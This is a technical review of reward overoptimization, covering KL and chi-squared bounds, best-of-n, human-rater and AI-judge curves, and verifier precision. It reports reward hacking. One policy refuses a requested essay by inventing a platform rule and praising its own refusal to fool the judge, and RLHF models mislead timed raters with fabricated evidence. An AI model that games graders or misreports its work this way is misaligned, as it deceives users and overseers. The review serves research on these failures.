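The farther policy produces the outputs with probabilities 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, so its KL is 0.7 ln 2.1 + 0.3 ln 0.45, or 0.280 nats, and its gap is 0.15. The nearer policy uses probabilities 1/3, 0.40 and 4/15, so its KL is 0.013 nats and its gap is 0.40. Wahi compares the largest gap possible when the developer can keep the base policy or switch to the alternative. This is 1/3 when the alternative is the farther policy, because the base policy has the larger gap, and 0.40 when it is the nearer one. The single-author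 preprint reports no new experiments on language models, but readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

A second example from Wahi shows that the problem can also arise in ordinary optimization. It has five responses and two proxies, one that overrates rare bad responses and one that overrates the most common bad response.

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
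| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base policy's average true reward is 0.31. Best-of-4 under proxy A raises it to 0.62, at a KL of 0.57 nats, mainly by returning response c more often. Under proxy B, best-of-4 returns response a about 94% of the time, and true reward drops to 0.05 at a KL of 0.49 nats. The same method, base policy and n, at nearly the same KL, can therefore double true reward or almost eliminate it, depending on the proxy. Wahi calculates that true reward under proxy A peaks at about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as n grows and response e comes to dominate the output.

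KL does limit how much the gap can grow if the proxy's errors are bounded. Let e be a response's proxy reward minus its true reward, and suppose e always lies within an interval of width M. Optimization changes the average of e by moving probability from some responses to others. The total probability it moves is the total variation distance between the policies, and moving it changes e by at most M per unit of probability. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). Combining the two gives

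|change in gap| ≤ M√(KL/2).

If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, e can range from −1 to 1, so M can be as large as 2. With no initial gap, the bound at 0.5 nats is 2√0.25 = 1, which is the largest gap two such rewards can have, so the bound is uninformative beyond 0.5 nats. Best-of-4 already exceeds 0.5 nats by the usual formula. Mroueh also bounds the total variation distance of best-of-n directly, without Pinsker's inequality, but that bound is informative only up to four samples instead of three.

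A smaller M would not make the bound useful at much larger KL. The right-hand side reaches M at 2 nats, whatever the scorer, and the average of e can never change by more than M, so the bound adds no information beyond that point. OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs typically covered roughly 10 nats.

### Coverage and chi-squared divergence

The Pinsker bound is weak partly because it assumes that optimization could move every bit of probability to the scorer's worst error. A more useful bound would take into account how large the errors usually are, which a developer can estimate by checking the scorer on samples from the base policy. Coverage makes this possible:

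C = E[π(y)/π₀(y)], averaged over responses from π.

KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, while coverage averages the ratio itself, so coverage increases much more when a policy concentrates on responses that were rare under the base. In the example where an exploit rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, KL is only 0.15 nats but coverage is about 100,000. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is C − 1.

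The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the change in the gap by √χ² times the standard deviation of the scoring error under the base policy. For best-of-n, Mroueh shows that χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is roughly n/2 for large n. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the initial gap is zero, the bound stays below 1 up to about 200 samples, whereas the Pinsker bound for the same scale stops being useful at four samples. The coverage bound can also differ between two scorers at the same n, because it is smaller for the scorer with smaller errors on base responses.

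Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that coverage also limits what any selection method can achieve. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on base responses. For any method and any achievable coverage C ≥ 16, there is a case where some policy with coverage at most C has a true reward at least ¼√(Cε²) higher than the method's. With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, the gap is at least 0.25. More samples cannot remove it, because the proxy does not contain the missing information.

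They also propose a replacement for best-of-n that penalizes chi-squared divergence by rejecting some of the sampled responses. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew under best-of-n, but did not fall under the replacement. The replacement's proxy reward stopped rising at a level set by the strength of the penalty. For such a method, n measures the compute used, and the penalty limits optimization.

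*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a chi-squared penalty from a definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy must correlate with true reward on the base policy's behavior, and it is hacked if optimizing it leaves true reward lower than the base policy's. In the paper's traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under normal driving, but the correlation breaks down when a policy optimizes for speed. The paper proves that proxy reward minus a suitable chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty can be smaller when the correlation is stronger.

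Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the divergence compares. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies take in a given situation, while theirs compares occupancy measures, or how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there. The difference matters for agents that act in an environment, since a slight change in steering can take a car to places the base policy never visits. They tested the approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training with human feedback. Penalizing divergence between occupancy measures gave better true reward in all four, and the chi-squared version tended to be less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty. They had to train an additional network to estimate the divergence.

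Neither proposal solves the problem of length. Coverage multiplies across tokens, while KL adds up. For small changes, 0.01 nats per token corresponds to a coverage of about 1.02 per token. If every token has that coverage, a 200-token response has a total coverage of about 52, and a 10,000-token response has one of about 10⁸⁶. Replacing KL with coverage would therefore push short and long responses even further apart on the horizontal axis.

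## What do the curves look like under human raters and AI judges?

Policies trained on human preferences or on an AI judge's grades can show the same overoptimization as the synthetic curves. However, most of these studies plot reward against training steps or proxy reward instead of KL, and each uses a different substitute for true reward, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not where they peak or how wide the gaps are.

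### Why few curves use live human ratings

Live human ratings are too expensive to use as the training reward, so a learned reward model usually replaces the raters. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 comparisons in *AlpacaFarm*. At that price, a run of 500 steps with 1,000 graded responses per step would cost $150,000.

Using people only to measure true reward is cheaper, but a full curve needs many points. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to compare one model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Testing three optimization methods at ten points each would cost about $7,300, and each new reward model would cost the same again. The points would also be noisy, because a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points with 805 comparisons. A three-point fall between two checkpoints could easily be chance. Halving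 the standard error takes four times as many comparisons.

### Two gaps behind human approval

A curve based on human ratings also leaves open whether the raters are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their training reward is the proxy reward, and their oracle reward is the true reward, which untimed experts can often establish. Between the two lies the human reward, the verdict of a person with limited time. The total gap is then the sum of two smaller ones:

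training − oracle = (training − human) + (human − oracle)

Suppose a policy averages 0.9 on the training reward, 0.8 on human approval and 0.5 on correctness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between training reward and correctness is 0.4, of which 0.1 comes from the reward model overestimating human approval and 0.3 from the raters overrating the answers. A plot that used ordinary human ratings as the true reward would show only the 0.1 gap.

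### Reward model against rater

Dubois and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model's scores and the preferences of real crowdworkers. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions, collected comparisons of its answers to 10,000 instructions, and trained a reward model on them. They then optimized against the reward model with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n outputs. They measured true quality as the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred the model's answer to one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, and plotted it against average proxy reward.

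The team repeated the experiment with two kinds of simulated annotator. One was a pool of 13 annotators built from different language models and prompts, with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random. The other was GPT-4 with a single prompt. In each version, the same kind of annotator supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts.

With labels from either humans or the noisy pool, the win rate rose with proxy reward and then fell. With GPT-4 labels, the win rate did not fall, and best-of-1024 appeared much better than PPO, which contradicted the human results.

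The team suspects that the difference comes from inconsistent labels, which produce a worse reward model that the policy then exploits. A single annotation differed from the majority of three from the same source at a rate of 0.35 for humans, 0.43 for the noisy pool and only 0.10 for GPT-4. Accuracy does not explain the difference, since GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators about as often as another human did (65% against 66%). When the team varied the design of the simulated pool, overoptimization was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the flipped labels, and it seemed to appear with flipped labels alone. Noisy labels carry less information per comparison, so this fits the earlier finding that reward models trained on less data are easier to game.

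The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4's labels were safe to optimize, because GPT-4 was also the final judge. Any stable preference it had that people don't share would have counted as quality. When crowdworkers judged a PPO model trained on GPT-4's labels, it won 50% of comparisons, compared with 44% for the model before optimization and 55% for a PPO model trained on human labels. These results cover only one checkpoint, so we can't tell from them whether human-judged quality would have fallen with further training.

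The human win rates also don't account for the raters' own errors. Best-of-16 raised the average answer length from 278 to 570 characters, and the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers, so their ratings alone don't show whether the added length was useful detail or padding.

### Rater against the correct answer

Wen and colleagues looked for that second gap on tasks with known answers. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The team hired 35 raters for the questions and 10 for the programs, and sampled 250 questions from each dataset.

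The study compares each model only before and after PPO, so it has no curve that could show a peak. It checked answers about the passages against a key set by several untimed readers, and programs against a full suite averaging 34 tests. In the table, the error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false-positive rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and is the share of those wrong outputs that raters accepted.

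| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple unit tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

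Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved.

The size of the effect depends on the measure. In the first row, the false-positive rate rose by 24 points, while the gap between approval and correctness grew by about 6. Approval equals correctness plus false approvals minus false rejections. The two kinds of error together rose by 15.6 points, so as a share of all verdicts, false approvals must have risen by about 11 points and false rejections by about 5. The average gap hides most of the raters' mistakes because false rejections offset false approvals.

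The trained question-answering model made its wrong answers harder to catch by inventing more convincing evidence and arguing more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the raters' tests. Carelessness doesn't explain the rise in raters' errors, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Control models trained directly on the oracle reward became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

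The programming result is partly a verifier result, because the training reward was a program that ran the two simplest tests for each problem. The team didn't have enough human evaluations to train a reward model for code, and they chose these tests because raters relied on similar ones. The program's results correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

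Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They call their own evidence partial ("not comprehensive" in the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*), but they believe the bugs alone threaten the conclusions.

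The rise in false positives is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does to raters. The false-positive rates before PPO depend much less on the disputed training, and they were already between 30% and 47%. Timed raters accepted many wrong outputs even before the models were optimized for approval, and an optimizer could exploit those errors.

### Predicting the human curve before optimizing

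Measuring a human curve directly requires new ratings at every point. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) instead forecasts the first part of the curve from ratings collected before any optimization. The method needs outputs that at least two people have rated, and each output's proxy score.

The method represents gentle optimization as reweighting a fixed set of outputs. It multiplies each output's probability by exp(t × proxy score), where t sets the strength, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For a given KL, no other reweighting achieves a higher average proxy reward, so this is an ideal optimizer. If K is the KL in nats, average human-rated quality changes by roughly

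gain ≈ A√K + BK

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, αd − βd² with d = √K. Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to gold rewards they measured after optimization, whereas Choi and colleagues calculate A and B in advance.

To derive the coefficients, let Z be an output's proxy score in standard deviations from the mean, and let J be its human score minus the average human score. Let s be the strength t multiplied by the standard deviation of the proxy scores. For small s, expanding the exponential gives

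gain ≈ E[JZ]s + ½E[JZ²]s²

K ≈ ½s² + ⅓E[Z³]s³

Solving the second line for s gives s ≈ √(2K) − ⅔E[Z³]K. Putting that into the first line and keeping terms up to K gives

A = √2 · E[JZ]

B = E[JZ²] − ⅔E[JZ]E[Z³]

A is the correlation between proxy and human scores, multiplied by the standard deviation of the human scores and by √2. The first part of B is negative when outputs with extreme proxy scores tend to be worse than average, and the second part corrects for skewed proxy scores. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate with the proxy at 0.5, so A is about 0.71. If the proxy scores are not skewed and E[JZ²] is −0.2, then B is −0.2. At 0.1 nats the predicted gain is 0.22 − 0.02, or about 0.20 standard deviations.

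Repeated ratings let the team measure truth separately from the proxy. In some tests, one person's ratings were the proxy and the other raters' scores were the truth, so one rater's mistake could not affect both. In other tests, GPT-4o or a reward model supplied the proxy scores. The team estimated A and B on 30% of the outputs and predicted the gain on the remaining 70%.

Including B reduced the average prediction error by 34% for summaries with a human rater as the proxy, 22% for summaries with GPT-4o as the proxy, and 26% for machine translations. For stories, the reduction was 6%, too small to distinguish from zero. A forecast based only on how reliable the ratings were did badly. With GPT-4o as the proxy, the forecast's average error was 0.151 and the actual gain was 0.068, so predicting no gain would have been more accurate.

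Choi and colleagues checked their forecasts mainly up to a KL of 0.10 nats, which is very little optimization. Even best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19 nats by the usual formula. Only four of the 2,101 best-of-n cases with 2 to 64 samples fell within that range. A negative B means the gains are starting to slow, but it does not imply that quality will later fall. The forecast therefore cannot locate the peak of a curve like those Gao and colleagues measured out to several nats.

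Real training can also fall short of the ideal reweighting. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. At an average KL of about 0.04 nats, the model achieved only about half the ideal gain. The test used a second reward model as ground truth instead of human ratings, so it measures how well the optimizer works, but not human approval.

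### Judges that reason and judges that don't

AI judges cost little enough to grade every response in a long training run, so researchers can trace their curves much further. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compares judges that output a grade immediately with judges that write out their reasoning first. The team fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the 0-to-9 grades given by a gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They also trained the main reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning.

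The team then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The horizontal axis shows training steps, up to 1,200, and the gold judge's grade on 1,000 new prompts serves as the true score.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up gaming it. Most eventually received the top grade of 9 from the training judge, while the gold judge's grades fell. With larger training judges, the gold judge's grades generally peaked higher and fell later, similar to the effect of larger learned reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

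A KL penalty did not prevent the gaming. The team trained the Llama-3.1-8B policy against the largest non-reasoning judge (14 billion parameters), using penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Gold grades showed a similar pattern of gaming at every weight. The weight sets the penalty per nat but doesn't fix the total KL the policy reaches, so this sweep doesn't show at what KL the gold grade peaks. It also covered only one judge and one policy.

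Policies trained with the main reasoning judges, which had 4 and 8 billion parameters, followed a very different curve. Their gold grades rose along with the training judge's grades, slowly until between 700 and 1,000 steps and then much faster. On a plot of the gap between the two grades, these policies would appear to have gamed their judges least.

When the team read the responses, they found the opposite. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The Llama policy, trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, refused to write the essay and cited an invented platform rule against essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response and a note praising the refusal as correct. The gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the response a 9. The Llama policy used the same strategy in every example the team inspected, more than 100 in all.

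Warnings in the gold judge's prompt did not stop the trick, which also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, which the team scored with GPT-4.1, the policy won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The proxy and gold curves both rose even though the user received no essay, so the small gap between them did not reveal the severe gaming.

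A judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict which curve it would produce. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold grade late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
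| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

High gold grades required training on the gold judge's reasoning. That training may also have passed the gold judge's blind spots on to the small judge, so a trick that fooled the small judge was likely to fool the gold judge too. The study does not test this explanation directly.

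### A rubric with a stronger judge as truth

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained with one company's judge and used a stronger judge from another company for the gold score. They trained Qwen3 models on medical questions, each with a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. The training judge, gpt-4o-mini, marked each criterion as satisfied or not, and the reward was the weighted share of satisfied criteria. Every 20 training steps, gpt-4o-mini and the gold judge, claude-sonnet-4-6, both graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a separate benchmark with physician-written rubrics. Claude cost about 20 times as much as gpt-4o-mini, too much to grade every response during training.

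For the 8-billion-parameter policy, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On a second pair of datasets, which covered science questions, gold scores also fell 22 points from their peak by step 600.

Yang and colleagues look for the two scores moving in opposite directions, which a constant bias in either judge cannot cause. They do not interpret the size of the gap between the scores, because such a bias could create it alone.

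Their results show why this caution matters, because two gaps of nearly the same size came with very different losses in quality. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the gap was about 40 points on the medical benchmark and 37 on the science benchmark. Over the same steps, the average gold score was 3 points below its peak on the medical questions and 17 points below its peak on the science questions.

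Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a falling gold score could still mislead if the gold judge's errors changed with the policy's style, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. On the science questions, every late answer ran to the length limit. This supports the view that quality really fell, although no human raters checked the scores.

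The training judge's mistakes were also almost all wrongful acceptances. At step 600 it rejected at most 3.1% of criteria that the gold judge accepted, but accepted far more that the gold judge rejected. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the average gap therefore almost equaled the share of criteria the training judge wrongly accepted. The raters in Wen and colleagues' first experiment made more mistakes in both directions, so their average gap understated their errors much more.

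The method that gives the paper its name drops a random part of each rubric at every training step. All responses to a prompt are graded on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable, but the policy cannot earn credit for the same easy criterion at every step. Dropping about half the criteria hardly changed the peak gold score on the medical questions (31.5% against 31.2%), but raised the average over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1%. On the science questions, that average rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. The judge and the full rubrics were the same in both conditions, so a curve's label would need to state how training used the grades as well as which judge gave them.

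### Reading across the human and judge curves

| Study | Score optimized | Horizontal axis | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Reward model trained on human or simulated labels | Average proxy reward | Win rate according to the same kind of annotator |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward model, or two unit tests | None (before and after PPO) | Answer key, or full test suite |
| Choi and colleagues | One human rater, an AI judge or a reward model | KL, mainly up to 0.10 nats | Separate human ratings; a second reward model in the training test |
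| *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* | Grades from a fine-tuned judge | Training steps | Grades from gpt-oss-120b |
| Yang and colleagues | Rubric scores from gpt-4o-mini | Training steps | Rubric scores from claude-sonnet-4-6 |

Quality rises and then falls with crowdworkers' labels, fine-tuned judges and rubric grading, so the pattern is not limited to Gao and colleagues' synthetic labels. Comparisons within a study are also informative when only one thing changes, such as the size of the judge or the share of the rubric left out of training.

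The positions of the peaks can't be compared directly, because Yang and colleagues' peak is at a training step, 240, while Dubois and colleagues' peaks are at values of proxy reward. Converting steps into KL requires a record of the KL during that run. Even if KL grew with the square of the number of steps in every run, step 240 would mean 2.9 nats in a run that had reached 0.5 by step 100, but only 0.29 in one that had reached 0.05. The batch size, learning rate and reward can all change how fast KL grows at first. Proxy reward is no easier to convert, since different reward models use different scales.

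The heights of the curves are not directly comparable either. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, 50% means that annotators preferred the model's answers as often as Davinci003's, while 31.2% in Yang and colleagues' experiment is a weighted share of rubric criteria. Rescaling could give the scores a common spread, but it would not make the two ground-truth measures equally strict. Timed raters miss errors that a full test suite would catch, and a gold judge can accept a refusal that a person would reject at once.

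Choi and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they tested human and AI proxies on the same collection of summaries at a known KL. At 0.10 nats, the average gain in human-rated quality was 0.215 with a human rater as the proxy and 0.068 with GPT-4o. This difference does not establish that human ratings are three times as good a target, because the first figure averages over 32 combinations of proxy and human target and the second over only four, and the team warns that the units are not comparable between the two. Both figures are gains in quality, not gaps, and were measured after less optimization than best-of-2 usually applies.

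## Why does a pass-or-fail verifier trace a different curve?

Under best-of-n with a pass-or-fail verifier, true reward usually doesn't peak and then fall. As n grows, more of the returned responses pass, and accuracy rises with the pass rate until both level off. The final gap between them depends on the share of passing responses that are wrong. A verifier gives every passing response the same score, whereas the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments could keep ranking one high-scoring response above another. Reinforcement learning against the same verifier isn't guaranteed to follow this pattern, because it can make some passing responses more likely than others.

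### Best-of-n when most responses tie

Suppose the base policy passes the verifier with probability q on some prompt. The developer draws n responses and returns one that passes, choosing at random if several do. If none passes, the developer returns any of the n. The returned response fails only when all n samples fail, so it passes with probability

Q = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Because the choice among tied responses is random, a returned response that passes is an ordinary draw from the base policy's passing responses. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, Q/q, and the probability of every failing response by (1 − Q)/(1 − q). The KL is the average logarithm of these factors over the returned responses:

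KL = Q ln(Q/q) + (1 − Q) ln[(1 − Q)/(1 − q)].

As n grows, Q approaches 1 and the KL approaches its upper bound, ln(1/q). Once nearly every returned response passes, extra samples give the developer little more to select on.

Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely answers. There, q is 0.5, so the KL can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The limit would be the same if millions of different programs shared each of the two scores, because the usual formula is accurate for rare individual responses only when no scores tie.

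### Precision stays the same as n grows

Verifier precision, P, is the share of passing responses that are correct. Best-of-n draws at random from the passing responses, so it doesn't change precision on a given prompt. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, accuracy is P × Q, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy is (1 − P) × Q. The table shows a prompt with q = 0.1 and P = 0.8.

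| n | Pass rate | Accuracy | Gap | Exact KL | KL by the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.29 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.30 | 4.55 |

The gap and accuracy both grow tenfold, so true reward never falls. Between 64 and 256 samples, the usual KL formula adds 1.4 nats, although the policy barely changes. A plot based on that formula would make the verifier appear to hold up under much more optimization than took place.

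Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same result for a system that returns nothing when no sample passes. Its chance of success is the precision multiplied by the chance that at least one sample passes. The paper also covers selecting the highest-scoring response, where accuracy tends towards the share of correct responses at the top of the score range. With a graded scorer, a larger n keeps raising the selected response's score, and true reward falls if the scorer's worst errors are concentrated among high scores. A binary verifier has only one passing score, so once one sample passes, a larger n can't raise the selected score any further.

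The curve's shape comes from the pass-or-fail verdict, so an AI judge that answers yes or no follows it too. Iyengar analyzed verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, respectively. Voting barely helped because the judges made the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same vote cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points.

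Real verifiers also reject some correct responses. If a share m of the failing responses is correct, the accuracy of best-of-n is

P × Q + m × (1 − Q).

As n grows, best-of-n accuracy on a single prompt moves steadily from the base policy's accuracy, m, towards P, the share of passing responses that are correct. It rises if the verifier passes correct responses more often than wrong ones, which makes P greater than m, and falls if the verifier passes wrong ones more often. Accuracy therefore cannot rise and then fall on a single prompt, but the average over many prompts can if the verifier favours wrong responses on some of them, for example because the answer key is wrong.

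*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) studies sampling until a response passes. It shows that the shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks as the difference between those two acceptance rates grows. For the prompt in the table, with no limit on how far the policy may move, the paper's formula gives a shortfall of 0.20, the same as the final gap. The number of draws varies, averaging 1/q, or ten for this prompt, so there is no fixed n to plot. The KL is ln(1/q) from the start.

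### Hard prompts make the average gap grow late

Precision can vary widely between prompts and tends to be lowest on prompts that rarely produce a pass. For example, the base policy might pass on a second prompt once in 500 samples (q = 0.002), with only a tenth of the passing responses correct. The table averages this prompt with the easier one above, and its last column pools the passing responses from both.

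| n | Gap, easier prompt | Gap, hard prompt | Average gap | Average accuracy | Correct share of passing responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 79% |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 77% |
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 60% |
| 4,096 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 45% |

At 16 samples, nearly all of the gap comes from the easier prompt. Between 16 and 256 samples, the average gap almost triples while average accuracy rises by only 0.09, because the hard prompt starts to produce passing responses and most of them are wrong. Precision on each prompt stays the same, but pooled precision falls because a larger share of the passing responses now comes from the hard prompt. Measuring only up to n = 16 would therefore miss most of the gap at n = 256.

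KL is not a reliable warning of a large gap either. At 256 samples, the hard prompt's gap is nearly twice the easier prompt's, but its KL is lower, at 1.82 nats compared with 2.30.

Difficulty varies this much in practice. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured rates for individual problems give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

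In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked whether passes on hard problems are less trustworthy. They grouped mathematics problems by how many samples it took to get at least one pass and one fail, then had human experts and two language models recheck randomly chosen passing responses.

| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to human experts | Wrong, according to DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Wrong, according to Qwen2.5-72B-IT |
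|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

All three sets of figures rise with the number of attempts, but DS-R1-Qwen-32B found only about half as many errors as the experts did, and Qwen2.5-72B-IT about a quarter as many. A plot that used either model as the gold reward would therefore show a much smaller gap for the same responses. The paper focuses especially on lucky guesses, meaning right answers reached by faulty reasoning, which checking against an answer key cannot detect.

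The rise has a simple explanation. Suppose the verifier passes a share ε of wrong responses and every correct one, and that a problem passes once in N samples. A little algebra gives the wrong share of its passing responses as

ε(N − 1)/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.05, this is 5% at N = 2, 16% at N = 4 and 37% at N = 8. When the pass rate is low, correct responses are rare, but the verifier still makes mistakes about as often as before. Rao and colleagues prove that the expected wrong share rises with N. The experts' figures start much higher than those in this example and rise less steeply, so a single error rate for all problems would not fit them.

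In another test, the team replaced 20% of the answer keys with "0" and measured how often at least one sampled response matched a corrupted key. The rate was 4.3% with two samples per problem and 28.1% with 16. If every sample had the same chance of matching, the first figure would imply a chance of about 2.2% per sample. The simple binary model's formula for Q would then predict 30% for 16 samples, close to the measured rate.

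### What unit tests let through

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured precision for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their verifier was the original unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. Extended versions of both collections, with many more tests, served as the true reward. The team drew at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

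The tests' errors were concentrated in some tasks. Precision was below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks. Many of the wrong solutions contained ordinary bugs. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to integers, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Selecting solutions with a verifier can favor accidental passes like this one as well as deliberate tricks, and the gap includes both.

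Weaker models had lower precision, meaning a larger share of their passing solutions was wrong. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing solutions are, the weak model can't catch up by resampling, however many samples it draws. On both benchmarks, several models' passing solutions were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o.

Iyengar's results seem to show the opposite. On the same HumanEval data, the verifier's false-positive rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but reports the share of wrong solutions that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues compare models by the share of passing solutions that are wrong.

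A strong model's mistakes can be harder for the tests to catch and still make up a smaller share of its passing solutions, because it makes far fewer of them. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its wrong solutions. Wrong solutions then make up 12% of its passes. For a strong model that is right 85% of the time, with 31% of its wrong solutions passing, they make up only 5%. The height at which the gap levels off depends on this share, so working out a verifier's curve requires measuring it for the particular base policy.

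### When a wrong answer costs something

So far a wrong answer has scored 0, the same as returning nothing. But a bug that reaches users can do harm, so Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty c. If no sample passed, the system returned nothing and scored 0. A passing response is then worth P − c(1 − P) on average, where P is precision. This is positive only if P exceeds c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 4, precision has to be above 80%.

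The team tested penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 with up to 200 samples per HumanEval task, and averaged over 1,000 random orderings of the samples. At a penalty of 4, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero, so the model should not attempt the task. These optima ignore the compute needed to generate the samples.

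A simplified version of their setup shows why more sampling stops helping so soon. Based on measurements from Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Solutions are correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formulas above, precision is 96% on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones.

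| Attempt | Chance that it returns a correct solution | Chance that it returns a wrong solution | Penalty at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 5.1 |
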